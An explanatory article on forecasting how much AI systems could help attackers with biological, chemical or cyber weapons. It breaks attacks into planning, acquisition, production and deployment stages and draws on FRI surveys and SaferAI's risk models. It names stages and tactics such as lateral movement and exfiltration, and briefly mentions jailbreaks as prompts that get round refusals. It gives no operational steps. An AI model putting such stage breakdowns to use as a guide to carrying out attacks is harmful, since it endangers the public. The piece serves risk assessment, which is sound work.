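# Forecasting AI uplift to weapons attacks with one question per attack stage

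## What is an attack-chain question tree, and what single question does it replace?

An attack-chain question tree is a set of linked forecasting questions about one kind of attack, with one question for each stage the attacker has to get through. Forecasters answer each question with a probability, and multiplying the answers gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Researchers who study AI risk build these trees to estimate how much an AI system would help someone attack with a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. The tree replaces the single question of how much AI would affect the whole attack.

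Forecasters want to estimate uplift, the increase in attackers' chance of success due to access to an AI system, compared with the same attackers without it. As in a medical trial, the comparison has two arms. Attackers in the AI arm have the system, while those in the baseline arm have everything else, including the internet and any training they already had. Forecasters can express uplift as a difference or a ratio, and the same forecast can sound mild in one form and alarming in the other. If AI raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the chance has tripled, which is an increase of 0.2 percentage points.

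An attack chain is the ordered list of stages that must all succeed for an attack to succeed. A simple chain has four stages. In planning, the attacker chooses an aim and works out what it would require. In acquisition, the attacker gets the materials, tools or access that the plan calls for. In production, the attacker uses these to make a working weapon. In deployment, the attacker uses the weapon against the target.

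A forecasting question also needs a resolution, a stated test that settles the question so that people can score the forecasts. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* runs to 1 January 2030. Under its criteria, an event counts only if an engineered biological entity caused widespread disease, so a natural pandemic would not count, however deadly.

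### The chain rule

Each question after the first is conditional. It concerns only those attackers who have passed every earlier stage, and the answer to it is a conditional stage probability. With a vertical bar for "given", the chain rule for four stages is:

P(attack succeeds) = P(planning) × P(acquisition | planning) × P(production | planning, acquisition) × P(deployment | planning, acquisition, production)

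Counting attackers shows why this holds. Suppose N attackers start, A of them complete planning, B of those complete acquisition, C of those complete production and D of those complete deployment. The four conditional probabilities are A/N, B/A, C/B and D/C. In their product, A, B and C cancel, leaving D/N, the share of attackers who complete all four stages. This result does not require the stages to be independent.

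This depends on the forecaster supplying each stage's success rate among the attackers who reach it. An unconditional stage rate is the chance that a stage succeeds if every attacker attempts it, including those who would never have reached it. Unconditional rates are often easier to find, because a laboratory can give everyone the same task, but multiplying them together does not generally give D/N.

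To estimate uplift, forecasters go through the chain twice, once for each arm. The ratio of the two results is the product of the four stage ratios, so a stage where AI makes no difference contributes a factor of 1.

### A single question in use

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, published a survey that used a single question. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%.

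The respondents then forecast the same risk again under hypothetical conditions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the survey, lists thirteen AI capability scenarios and gives 2028 as the year of the forecast risk. In one scenario, AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of experiments. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% in that scenario, and the generalists' answers were similar. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

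A fivefold rise is striking, but it is hard to know what to do with it, because experts can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose two experts both answer 1.5% in the survey. One thinks that AI helps untrained people with planning. The other thinks that planning never held anybody back, and that AI matters because it can coach a beginner through production. They would want different safeguards, and a trial that found AI useless for laboratory work should change only the second expert's mind.

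The comparison is also less exact than one between two arms of a trial. The 0.3% is a forecast for the world the respondent expects, which already includes AI. The 1.5% is conditional on a test score, which is not the same as a group of attackers getting access to a system. The risk of an epidemic also depends on how many people try to cause one, so AI could raise it by tempting more people to try, without improving anyone's chance of success.

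Another of FRI's conditions comes closer to identifying where in an attack AI helps. The median expert gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a demanding laboratory procedure. The figure was 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Screening works at the acquisition stage, so the respondents may have thought defenders could still stop an attack there. But the 0.4% is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction is due to screening.

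*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later FRI survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, shows the same problem more clearly. It asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded at a set of core laboratory tasks, against 5% of novices without it. The median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory led to about a twofold rise in forecast risk. Respondents may have thought that most of the danger came from skilled people, whom AI would help less, or they may have expected novices to fail at a later stage. The question also covered accidental releases, which involve no attack chain. These explanations are all reasonable, and they have quite different consequences for policy.

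*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-parameter model to estimate a narrower risk, that of epidemics caused by lone attackers. Righetti's estimate rises from 0.15% a year to 1.0% if AI gives substantial help with both laboratory work and operational planning. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. These totals are no more certain than FRI's, and Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. But his table shows where the increase comes from. AI raises the share of people with the technical skill and, among the less specialised groups, the share who would try in a given year. The share whom the authorities would catch or stop stays the same, even though the scenario includes AI help with operational planning.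 A reader who finds that odd can dispute that specific number.

### Where the stages come from

The idea of analyzing a disaster step by step is much older than this debate. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1953 memorandum on the probability of disaster by the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford reactors. He described a disaster as the end of a "chain of events", each a small malfunction or mistake, and proposed that analysts study the events one by one and then combine the results. Within eight months General Electric concluded that it could not get realistic numbers this way. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, the statisticians did not know the reactors, and the engineers did not know the statistics.

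Better tools came from the Minuteman missile programme, which used fault trees. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fault trees from event trees, the other standard diagram. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to every combination of causes that could produce it, while an event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forwards through its possible consequences. An attack chain is the simplest kind of event tree, because failure at any stage ends the attack. It borrows from fault trees the AND gate, which needs every step to succeed, and the OR gate, which needs only one of several routes to succeed.

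The early estimates of reactor risk were absurdly low. In the 1960s a contractor put the probability of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower end of that range, a reactor would be expected to run for several hundred thousand times the age of the universe before a major accident. Bartel reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, blamed the error on common-cause accidents. If two pumps fail because the same crew maintained both badly, multiplying their failure rates as though they were independent understates the risk.

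The first full-scale study of this kind was WASH-1400, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission and published by the NRC in October 1975. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), limited data left WASH-1400's calculations uncertain, yet its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data supported. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticised the summary, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that WASH-1400 had identified as more important than engineers had thought. The study's account of where accidents start held up well, even though its headline probabilities deserved suspicion. Forecasters who build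 attack chains can reasonably hope for a similar result.

Computer security borrowed the idea of an attack chain from military doctrine. American targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and treats them as a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), at the defence company Lockheed Martin, described a network intruder's attack as a similar chain, seen from the defender's side. Their "kill chain" has seven phases, and a defender who blocks any one of them defeats that intrusion. They used it to decide where to put defences and did not assign probabilities to the phases. Each phase still depends on the earlier ones, and they point out that an analyst who detects an intruder at one phase can assume the earlier phases have already succeeded.

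OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them biology experts and half students, one written research task for each stage, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Accuracy scores were slightly higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The design matters more here than the result, because GPT-4 is now a very old model. Every participant did all five tasks in random order, each task concerned a different case, and nobody had to pass one stage to attempt the next. The scores therefore correspond to unconditional stage rates, and multiplying pass rates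 from such a test would not give the chance of completing a chain.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, derived six stages from OpenAI's five and added the probabilities that OpenAI's scheme lacked. They define each stage's probability as conditional on the success of all earlier stages, and note that, by the chain rule, multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability that the whole chain succeeds. They treat acquisition and delivery as OR gates because an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another, so a single small number for either stage would understate the risk.

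| Stage | Hutchins and colleagues (cyber) | OpenAI (biological) | Anterola and colleagues (biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | reconnaissance | ideation | ideation |
| Acquisition | no separate phase | acquisition | acquisition |
| Production | weaponization | magnification, formulation | enhancement, formulation |
| Deployment | delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, actions on objectives | release | delivery |
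| Outside the four | none | none | evasion |

The seven cyber phases match the attack stages only roughly. Five of them fall under deployment, presumably because a defender can watch that part of an intrusion on its own network. Evasion is an awkward sixth stage, since an attacker has to evade different defences at different points. Screening also appears twice in the scheme, as a barrier to acquisition and as something to evade at the end, and a forecaster who counted it both times would overestimate the attack's difficulty.

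### What forecasters gain, and what gets in the way

AI help has the most room to raise the overall chance of success at the stages attackers are least likely to pass. If they already pass a stage 80% of the time, AI help there can multiply the overall chance by at most 1.25, because no probability exceeds 1. If they pass it 1% of the time, the limit is a factor of 100. Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large uplift at the informational stages may not raise the chance of success much while the physical stages remain very hard. That is true of the absolute increase but not of the ratio, since doubling the chance of passing planning also doubles the overall chance if the later conditional probabilities stay the same. They also observe that most existing tests measure ideation and parts of enhancement, and that there are no agreed tests of AI help with formulation and delivery.

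Stage questions can also resolve sooner. FRI's question is about 2028, and by far the most likely outcome is no such epidemic. That outcome would favour the forecaster who said 0.3% over the one who said 1.5% by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01. The trial in the later FRI survey lasted eight weeks, and Parry and colleagues could show their forecasters the results three months after the first round of questions. The trial tested only laboratory skill, but the forecasters who had been wrong about that skill learned that they were.

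Most of the trouble with chains comes from the conditions, since each question depends on someone passing the stage before. If nobody passes a stage, the organisers cancel the next question and leave it unscored, which makes it a called-off question, so the people who forecast the later stages may never learn how well they did. Some stages can never be tested directly, because nobody can carry out a real deployment to see whether it works, and forecasters have to fall back on a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the real one. The stages are also correlated, because a skilled and well-funded attacker is more likely than others to pass every one of them. A forecaster who multiplies unconditional stage rates as if they were independent will therefore make the attack look too unlikely.

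## How are the stage questions chosen and written?

FRI asked experts which future events would most change their minds about a risk, and turned those events into questions. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, identified the steps an attacker must complete and asked for the probability of each one. Of the two kinds of question, only SaferAI's gives probabilities that a forecaster can multiply to get the chance of a successful attack. FRI's study is still useful because it measured which questions were worth asking, and quick guesses about this turned out to be unreliable.

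### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of the risk of human extinction from AI, which FRI ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The method would also suit other risks. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which FRI called the ultimate question. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that would shift this probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. For each event, they estimated how likely extinction would be if it happened. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

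A team at FRI turned these ideas into 75 questions that could be resolved. The team compared several versions of a question for each idea, looking for cases where it would resolve "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason. One idea was that AI systems might shut people out of ordinary life. The final question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

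Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and FRI used their answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to pick a shortlist. Thirteen questions went into a longer survey, two of them from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The same eight superforecasters spent around 20 minutes on each question, and eleven experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random. As a check, FRI had included two questions picked at random from those that both groups of judges ranked in the bottom half. The experts rated one of these second among the questions for 2030, so a quick screening can evidently discard good questions.

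To measure how informative a question was, McCaslin and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Write U for the ultimate event and c for the event in the candidate question. Each forecaster gives P(U), P(c) and P(U | c). The remaining probability follows from these:

P(U | not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)] / [1 − P(c)]

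For two probabilities p and q, the divergence of p from q is:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The value of information (VOI) is the average divergence between the forecaster's new and old beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

In its main results, FRI reports VOI as a share of its maximum. A question that settled U completely would have the maximum VOI, which is −P(U) × ln P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × ln[1 − P(U)]. The share is the fraction of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average.

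Suppose a forecaster puts U at 1%, gives c a 10% chance, and thinks U would be 5% likely if c happened. Then P(U | not c) is about 0.56%, and VOI is 0.0052 out of a maximum of 0.056, so the question scores about 9%. An event that would raise U to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening scores about 3%, so even a dramatic event makes a poor question if it almost certainly won't happen.

FRI compared 13 of its interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored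 6.3%, against 0.28% for the best popular one.

The interviews helped, but even the best question would have removed only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty. Only eight people rated the questions for this comparison, and one strong opinion could move a question a long way up the ranking. The scores also depend on forecasters knowing how much they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the forecasters as the questions resolve in 2030 to see whether they change their minds as much as they expected.

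### Why an indicator is not a stage

An FRI question is an indicator. Its answer changes the forecaster's estimate of the ultimate event, and the link between the two need not be causal. The ultimate event can still happen if the indicator does not. A stage in an attack chain is different because the attack cannot succeed without it, so P(U | not c) is zero. The general formula has two terms:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c)

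The second term is zero for a stage, which is why multiplying works, but it can be large for an indicator. In the example with a 5% risk if c happens, each term contributes half of the 1% total, so a forecaster who treated c as a stage and multiplied along the "yes" branch would miss half of the risk.

An indicator can also push forecasters in opposite directions. One of FRI's questions asked whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible by 2030. A "yes" would have multiplied the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 1.9 and the experts' estimate by 0.8. Only a handful of experts answered, so the 0.8 may be noise, but the method does allow such opposite shifts. Learning that an attacker has passed a stage, by contrast, can never lower the chance that the attack succeeds.

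Indicators also take more work to combine than stages. To build a tree from its four best questions, FRI had to ask the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no". A full tree of this size needs 31 probabilities, 15 for the indicators and 16 for the ultimate event. A chain of four stages needs four, because a failure at any stage ends the attack.

The writer of an indicator has more freedom than the writer of a stage question. FRI's writers adjusted thresholds when a question was too likely to resolve one way. If the writer of an acquisition question did this by counting attackers who had only half of what they needed, the production question would have to start from those attackers too, and its answer would change.

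### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues, who published SaferAI's method in December 2025, use both kinds of question. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The categories in SaferAI's cyber example allow 560 combinations, so the researchers kept the ones that past attacks and expert advice suggested were most relevant.
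2. Break each scenario into numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers without AI, using past rates, incident reports and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts to estimate the numbers again for attackers with AI.
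6. Combine the estimates in a simulation to get a range for the annual damage.

In step 5, experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to succeed at a given stage of the attack if a named benchmark task is the hardest the system can solve. Each expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each estimate is conditional on the benchmark result, which serves as an indicator.

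Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The simulation fits a distribution to each set of answers and draws from it many times. Each draw uses a single expert's answers for the whole scenario, so it never combines one expert's pessimism about one step with another's optimism about the next.

SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice false baseline probabilities. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was about to review, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false numbers.

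### When to split a stage, and when to stop

The method is to keep splitting a step until an expert could estimate each part and the parts separate the different ways AI could help. A narrow step is easier to think about and can be matched to a particular benchmark. Splitting also lets readers see where AI matters most.

But splitting also costs accuracy. An expert who estimates whether a state-backed group will break into a network draws on everything they know about such groups, including methods that nobody has written down. When the researchers replace this question with specific methods, they will miss some. Murray and colleagues add that experts who estimate narrow parts may each imagine a different attack, and the combined numbers may then describe no attack that could really happen. They therefore advise against four kinds of step:

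- steps whose outcome would send the attacker down different paths, since the later probabilities would depend on the path;
- steps that help the attacker but are not necessary;
- steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier step;
- parts of a step where the choice of parts would introduce more error than a single overall estimate. This is typical when there are data on how often the whole step succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

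The third kind leads to double counting, as with the screening that appeared twice in the six-stage biological scheme. If half of all attackers get caught at the end and a forecaster counts this in two stages, the product of the stage probabilities is half what it should be.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks. They took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and left out a tactic if failing at it would not end the attack. In some scenarios they set the probability of success at evasion to 100%, because the other steps already included the chance of getting caught. They sometimes did the same for early preparation. An attacker who fails at that stage never launches the attack, so they counted those failures as fewer attempts.

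They split a tactic further only when AI would help with some techniques more than with others, and only into techniques the attack needed. For the most capable state attackers, they often kept to the broad tactic because outsiders do not know how these groups would carry it out. They also left steps whole if attackers almost always pass them, and did not ask for AI estimates where the baseline chance of success was 85% or higher. Improving such a step could raise the overall chance of success by a factor of at most 1.18, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other steps.

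### Three ways to combine steps

After splitting a step, the researchers need a rule for combining its parts. SaferAI uses AND and OR gates, and assumes that an attacker at an OR gate can try every route. It adds a CHOICE gate for cases where trying one route rules out the others, for example because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. Murray and colleagues describe the CHOICE gate only in words, but it can be written as a formula if w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of attackers who pick each route. The table applies each gate to two steps or routes with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, then shows the results if AI doubles the 0.2 to 0.4.

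| Gate | Formula | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | p₁ × p₂ × … | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| OR | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| CHOICE, with half of attackers on each route | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.40 |

In the AND gate, p₂ is conditional on success at the first step. The OR formula assumes the routes fail independently.

The same help from AI can double the chance of success with an AND gate, because all of the improvement passes through to the total. With an OR gate, it may raise the chance by about a third, because some attackers would have succeeded by the other route anyway. Choosing the wrong gate therefore gives the wrong estimate of uplift.

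The CHOICE gate gives AI another way to help. If AI persuades everybody to take the better route without improving either one, the probability of success rises from 0.25 to 0.30. A test of how well people carry out each route would miss this gain, so a forecaster would need a separate question about which route they choose.

Routes often share a step, and the forecaster must count that step only once. Suppose two routes both begin with the same step, which succeeds half the time, after which each route succeeds 40% of the time. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32. A forecaster who calculated 0.2 for each full route and then combined the two with the OR formula would get 0.36, which is too high because it gives the attacker a second chance at the shared step after failing it.

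### What happens to routes that nobody listed

No list of routes is complete. The usual remedy is a leak term, written here as ℓ, which is the probability that the attacker succeeds by some route that is not on the list. It changes the OR formula to:

P = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term matters but set it to zero for simplicity. This underestimates the probability of success in both arms. With a leak of 0.1, the baseline in the OR example would be 0.50 instead of 0.44.

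Leaving out unlisted routes can bias the uplift ratio in either direction. If those routes work equally well with and without AI, leaving them out overstates the ratio. In the example, the ratio is 1.32 without a leak and 1.25 with a constant leak of 0.1. But if AI is good at finding routes that nobody had thought of, and raises the leak from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.42 and a model without a leak understates it. The second case is more worrying, because finding unexpected routes is one of the things people fear AI will do. Murray and colleagues accept that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. They argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, which is plausible for a forecast that short but much less so for one that runs to 2030.

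A zero leak also makes defences look more effective than they are. If defenders block both listed routes, a model without a leak gives a success probability of exactly zero, when the true figure in the example would be 0.1, or 0.3 with AI. Forecasters shouldn't believe the zero, but they can easily forget where it came from once it is part of a larger calculation.

For an AND gate, a zero leak means that nobody can succeed without passing every listed step. This can fail if the writer defines a step by what the attacker does. For example, someone who obtains a finished weapon skips production, but still passes if the question is whether the attacker has a working weapon. Stage questions should therefore ask what the attacker has achieved, not how.

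### What the nine cyber models found

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They compared a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help with two levels of AI. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, and the second was a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in Cybench and BountyBench, the two benchmarks they used.

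AI at the October 2025 level raised expected annual damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage rose most for amateur phishing, mainly because, according to the estimators, AI could write personalised emails and gather information about the targets. Estimated risk rose significantly again at the higher level of AI. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. No single factor among the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success and damage drove the increase across scenarios, although attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Execution, impact and initial access gained most among the tactics, but the gains for each varied a lot between scenarios.

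Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. For the other eight models, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, playing five invented cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in places more than ten times the language model's. The disagreement was mostly about quantities that are not part of the chain of attack stages, which is a good reason to leave them out of it.

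In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI at the October 2025 level appeared to lower the risk. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder or mislead the attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, which by itself lowered the average. Part of the apparent drop in risk therefore came from using different sources for the baseline and AI estimates. The same forecasters should make both estimates, in the same format.

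The researchers present the results as illustrations, not forecasts, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. This caution is justified, because eight of the nine models rest on estimates from one language model, and public data on failed cyberattacks are so scarce that even the baselines are uncertain. The benchmark levels have also dated quickly. The best result on Cybench was 55% in October 2025, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put it at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as saturated. Real systems now score close to the level assumed for the hypothetical system on Cybench. The results about method, such as which numbers experts can agree on, are more durable.

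### How much one stage can matter

Anterola and colleagues give an example of how much the product of the stage probabilities depends on individual stages. They needed probabilities for attackers in the middle of a five-level skill scale who try to take over a company's whole network. Nobody had estimated these, so they borrowed the ones from SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies, which multiply to 0.084.

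The two attacks have different bottlenecks. SaferAI's model showed the largest gains from AI at initial access and execution. Tests of AI systems on a simulated company network suggested that the hard parts of a takeover were lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others) and exfiltration (getting data out). Anterola and colleagues therefore held the other stages fixed and varied lateral movement from 0.50 to 0.80 and exfiltration from 0.70 to 0.95. The product of the stage probabilities then ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12.

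Neither range looks extreme, since two experts could easily disagree about whether a step succeeds half the time or four times in five. But the top of the lateral movement range is 1.6 times the bottom, and the top of the exfiltration range is 1.36 times the bottom, so together they change the product by a factor of about 2.2. AI doubling the chance of success would have about the same effect, so uncertainty about two stages could hide a substantial uplift or be mistaken for one. Anterola and colleagues call the 0.084 a placeholder and don't use it to estimate total harm. They instead used the share of runs that AI systems completed on the simulated network, which in effect answers a whole-chain question by experiment.

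Disagreements about low probabilities can change the product of the stage probabilities more than disagreements about high ones. If one expert gives a stage 1% and another gives it 10%, their products differ tenfold even if they agree about everything else. Answers of 50% and 80% are further apart in percentage points, but they change the product by a factor of only 1.6. When time is short, forecasters should spend it on the stages where experts' answers differ by the largest ratio.

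The cyber models use the same logic to divide the uplift among the stages. When overall success is the product of the stage success rates, its logarithm is a sum, so each stage contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its success rates in the two arms. If AI doubles success at planning, multiplies it by 1.5 at production and changes nothing else, overall success triples. Planning's share of the uplift is then ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, and production's is 37%. These shares do not depend on the order of the stages or on how hard each stage was to begin with.

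### A model set of questions

A small set of questions for the four-stage chain can cover all of this, but some terms have to keep the same meaning throughout. An attacker is anyone who meets a written profile of skill, money and number of helpers and who starts an attempt during 2027. The period for the whole chain is 12 months from the start of the attempt. Attackers in the AI arm have unrestricted use of one named AI system, in the version available on a stated date. Attackers in the baseline arm have everything the AI arm has except that system.

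| Stage | Baseline arm | AI arm | The attacker passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1. What is the probability that an attacker without the AI system completes planning? | 2. What is the probability that an attacker with the AI system completes planning? | reviewers who do not know the arm agree that the plan meets a checklist written beforehand |
| Acquisition | 3. If an attacker without the AI system has completed planning, what is the probability that they complete acquisition? | 4. If an attacker with the AI system has completed planning, what is the probability that they complete acquisition? | the attacker has everything that the plan requires |
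| Production | 5. If an attacker without the AI system has completed planning and acquisition, what is the probability that they complete production? | 6. If an attacker with the AI system has completed planning and acquisition, what is the probability that they complete production? | an independent test shows that the weapon works |
| Deployment | 7. If an attacker without the AI system has completed planning, acquisition and production, what is the probability that they complete deployment? | 8. If an attacker with the AI system has completed planning, acquisition and production, what is the probability that they complete deployment? | the attacker uses the weapon and it has the effect that the question names |

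Multiplying the odd-numbered answers gives the baseline chance of success, and multiplying the even-numbered answers gives the chance with AI. The two forms of uplift are the difference and the ratio between these chances. The two questions in each pair have the same attacker profile, period, condition and test, and differ only in access to the AI system. If the planning checklist were stricter in one question than in the other, the ratio between their answers would partly reflect the checklist as well as the effect of AI.

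For real attackers, most of the tests in the table would need a proxy, and if nobody in an arm passed a stage, the organisers would have to call off that arm's later questions.

The conditions list every earlier stage, which makes the later questions long. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues used a shorter form that asked experts to assume only that the attacker had passed the previous tactic. The two forms give the same answer if nobody can reach a tactic without passing all the earlier ones. But their tactics do not come in a fixed order, so an expert could imagine an attacker who had skipped one, which the longer wording prevents.

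The stage questions need to share one time limit. If each question allowed its own 12 months, an attacker could spend four years on the chain and still pass every stage. The product of the stage probabilities would then describe a much more patient attacker than a whole-chain question with a 12-month limit. With a shared limit, a forecaster answering the deployment questions has to account for attackers who finish production with only weeks left.

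Pass-or-fail tests also lose some detail. An attacker with an excellent plan and one whose plan barely meets the checklist both go on to acquisition, and the forecaster has to give one probability that covers both. The tests also don't distinguish attackers who succeed the first time from those who fail once and try again. The simplest rule is to count all tries within the period as one attempt, which succeeds if any of them does.

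Two further questions stay outside the product, and forecasters answer each of them with and without the AI system:

- 9. How many attackers who fit the profile will start an attempt during 2027?
- 10. What is the probability that an attacker who fits the profile completes all four stages within 12 months?

Question 9 is about the number of attempts. Suppose AI raises that number from 10 to 15 and the chance of success from 2% to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.45, which is 2.25 times as many, but the chance of success is only 1.5 times as high. A forecaster who counted greater interest in attacking as part of the planning stage would report the uplift as 2.25 times. "Starts an attempt" therefore needs a definition, such as having spent money on the attack, and the same definition must determine who is counted in questions 1 and 2. Murray and colleagues also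 separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster. They note that more people would probably try if success became more likely, but their models leave this link out.

Question 10 covers the whole chain and is used to check the other eight. Suppose a forecaster's four baseline answers are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.012, but the same forecaster answers 0.05 to question 10, which contradicts them. The forecaster may have had in mind a route that the stage questions exclude, given stage rates for all attackers instead of only those who reach each stage, or guessed the 0.05 carelessly. The organisers should show the forecaster both numbers and ask for an explanation before they combine any answers.

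Software can catch simpler mistakes. FRI's survey checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent with one another and asked them to revise any that were not. One of SaferAI's human experts gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline figure. Showing the baseline answer next to the AI question would probably have prevented this. The form should still accept a lower number if the forecaster means it, since AI can mislead people.

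The number of questions grows quickly if the organisers ask about several AI systems. With five levels of capability, a four-stage chain needs four baseline questions and 20 for the AI arm. SaferAI's ransomware model had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert had to make up to 50 estimates, give a range and a reason for each, and then do a second round. Murray and colleagues estimate that one scenario takes each expert up to a month of part-time work. For most forecasting groups, that is a strong reason to use four stages instead of ten.

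## Why does multiplying correlated stages make an attack look too unlikely?

People who get through one stage of an attack are, on average, more capable than those who fail it, so they are likely to do better at the next stage too. Multiplying unconditional stage rates gives too low a probability because it assumes that people who pass planning are no better than the average attacker at acquisition, and that those who pass both are no better than average at production.

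### One skilled attacker in ten

A hypothetical population of attackers shows how large the error can be. One attacker in ten is skilled and passes each of the four stages with probability 0.8, while the other nine pass each stage with probability 0.1. Among attackers of the same type, the stages are independent, so a skilled attacker who has passed planning is no more likely to pass acquisition than any other skilled attacker.

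If everybody attempted planning, the success rate would be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the rate is the same for the other three stages. Multiplying the four unconditional rates gives 0.17⁴, or about 0.0008. But skilled attackers complete the chain with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, and the others with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. For the whole population:

P(all four stages) = 0.1 × 0.4096 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.041

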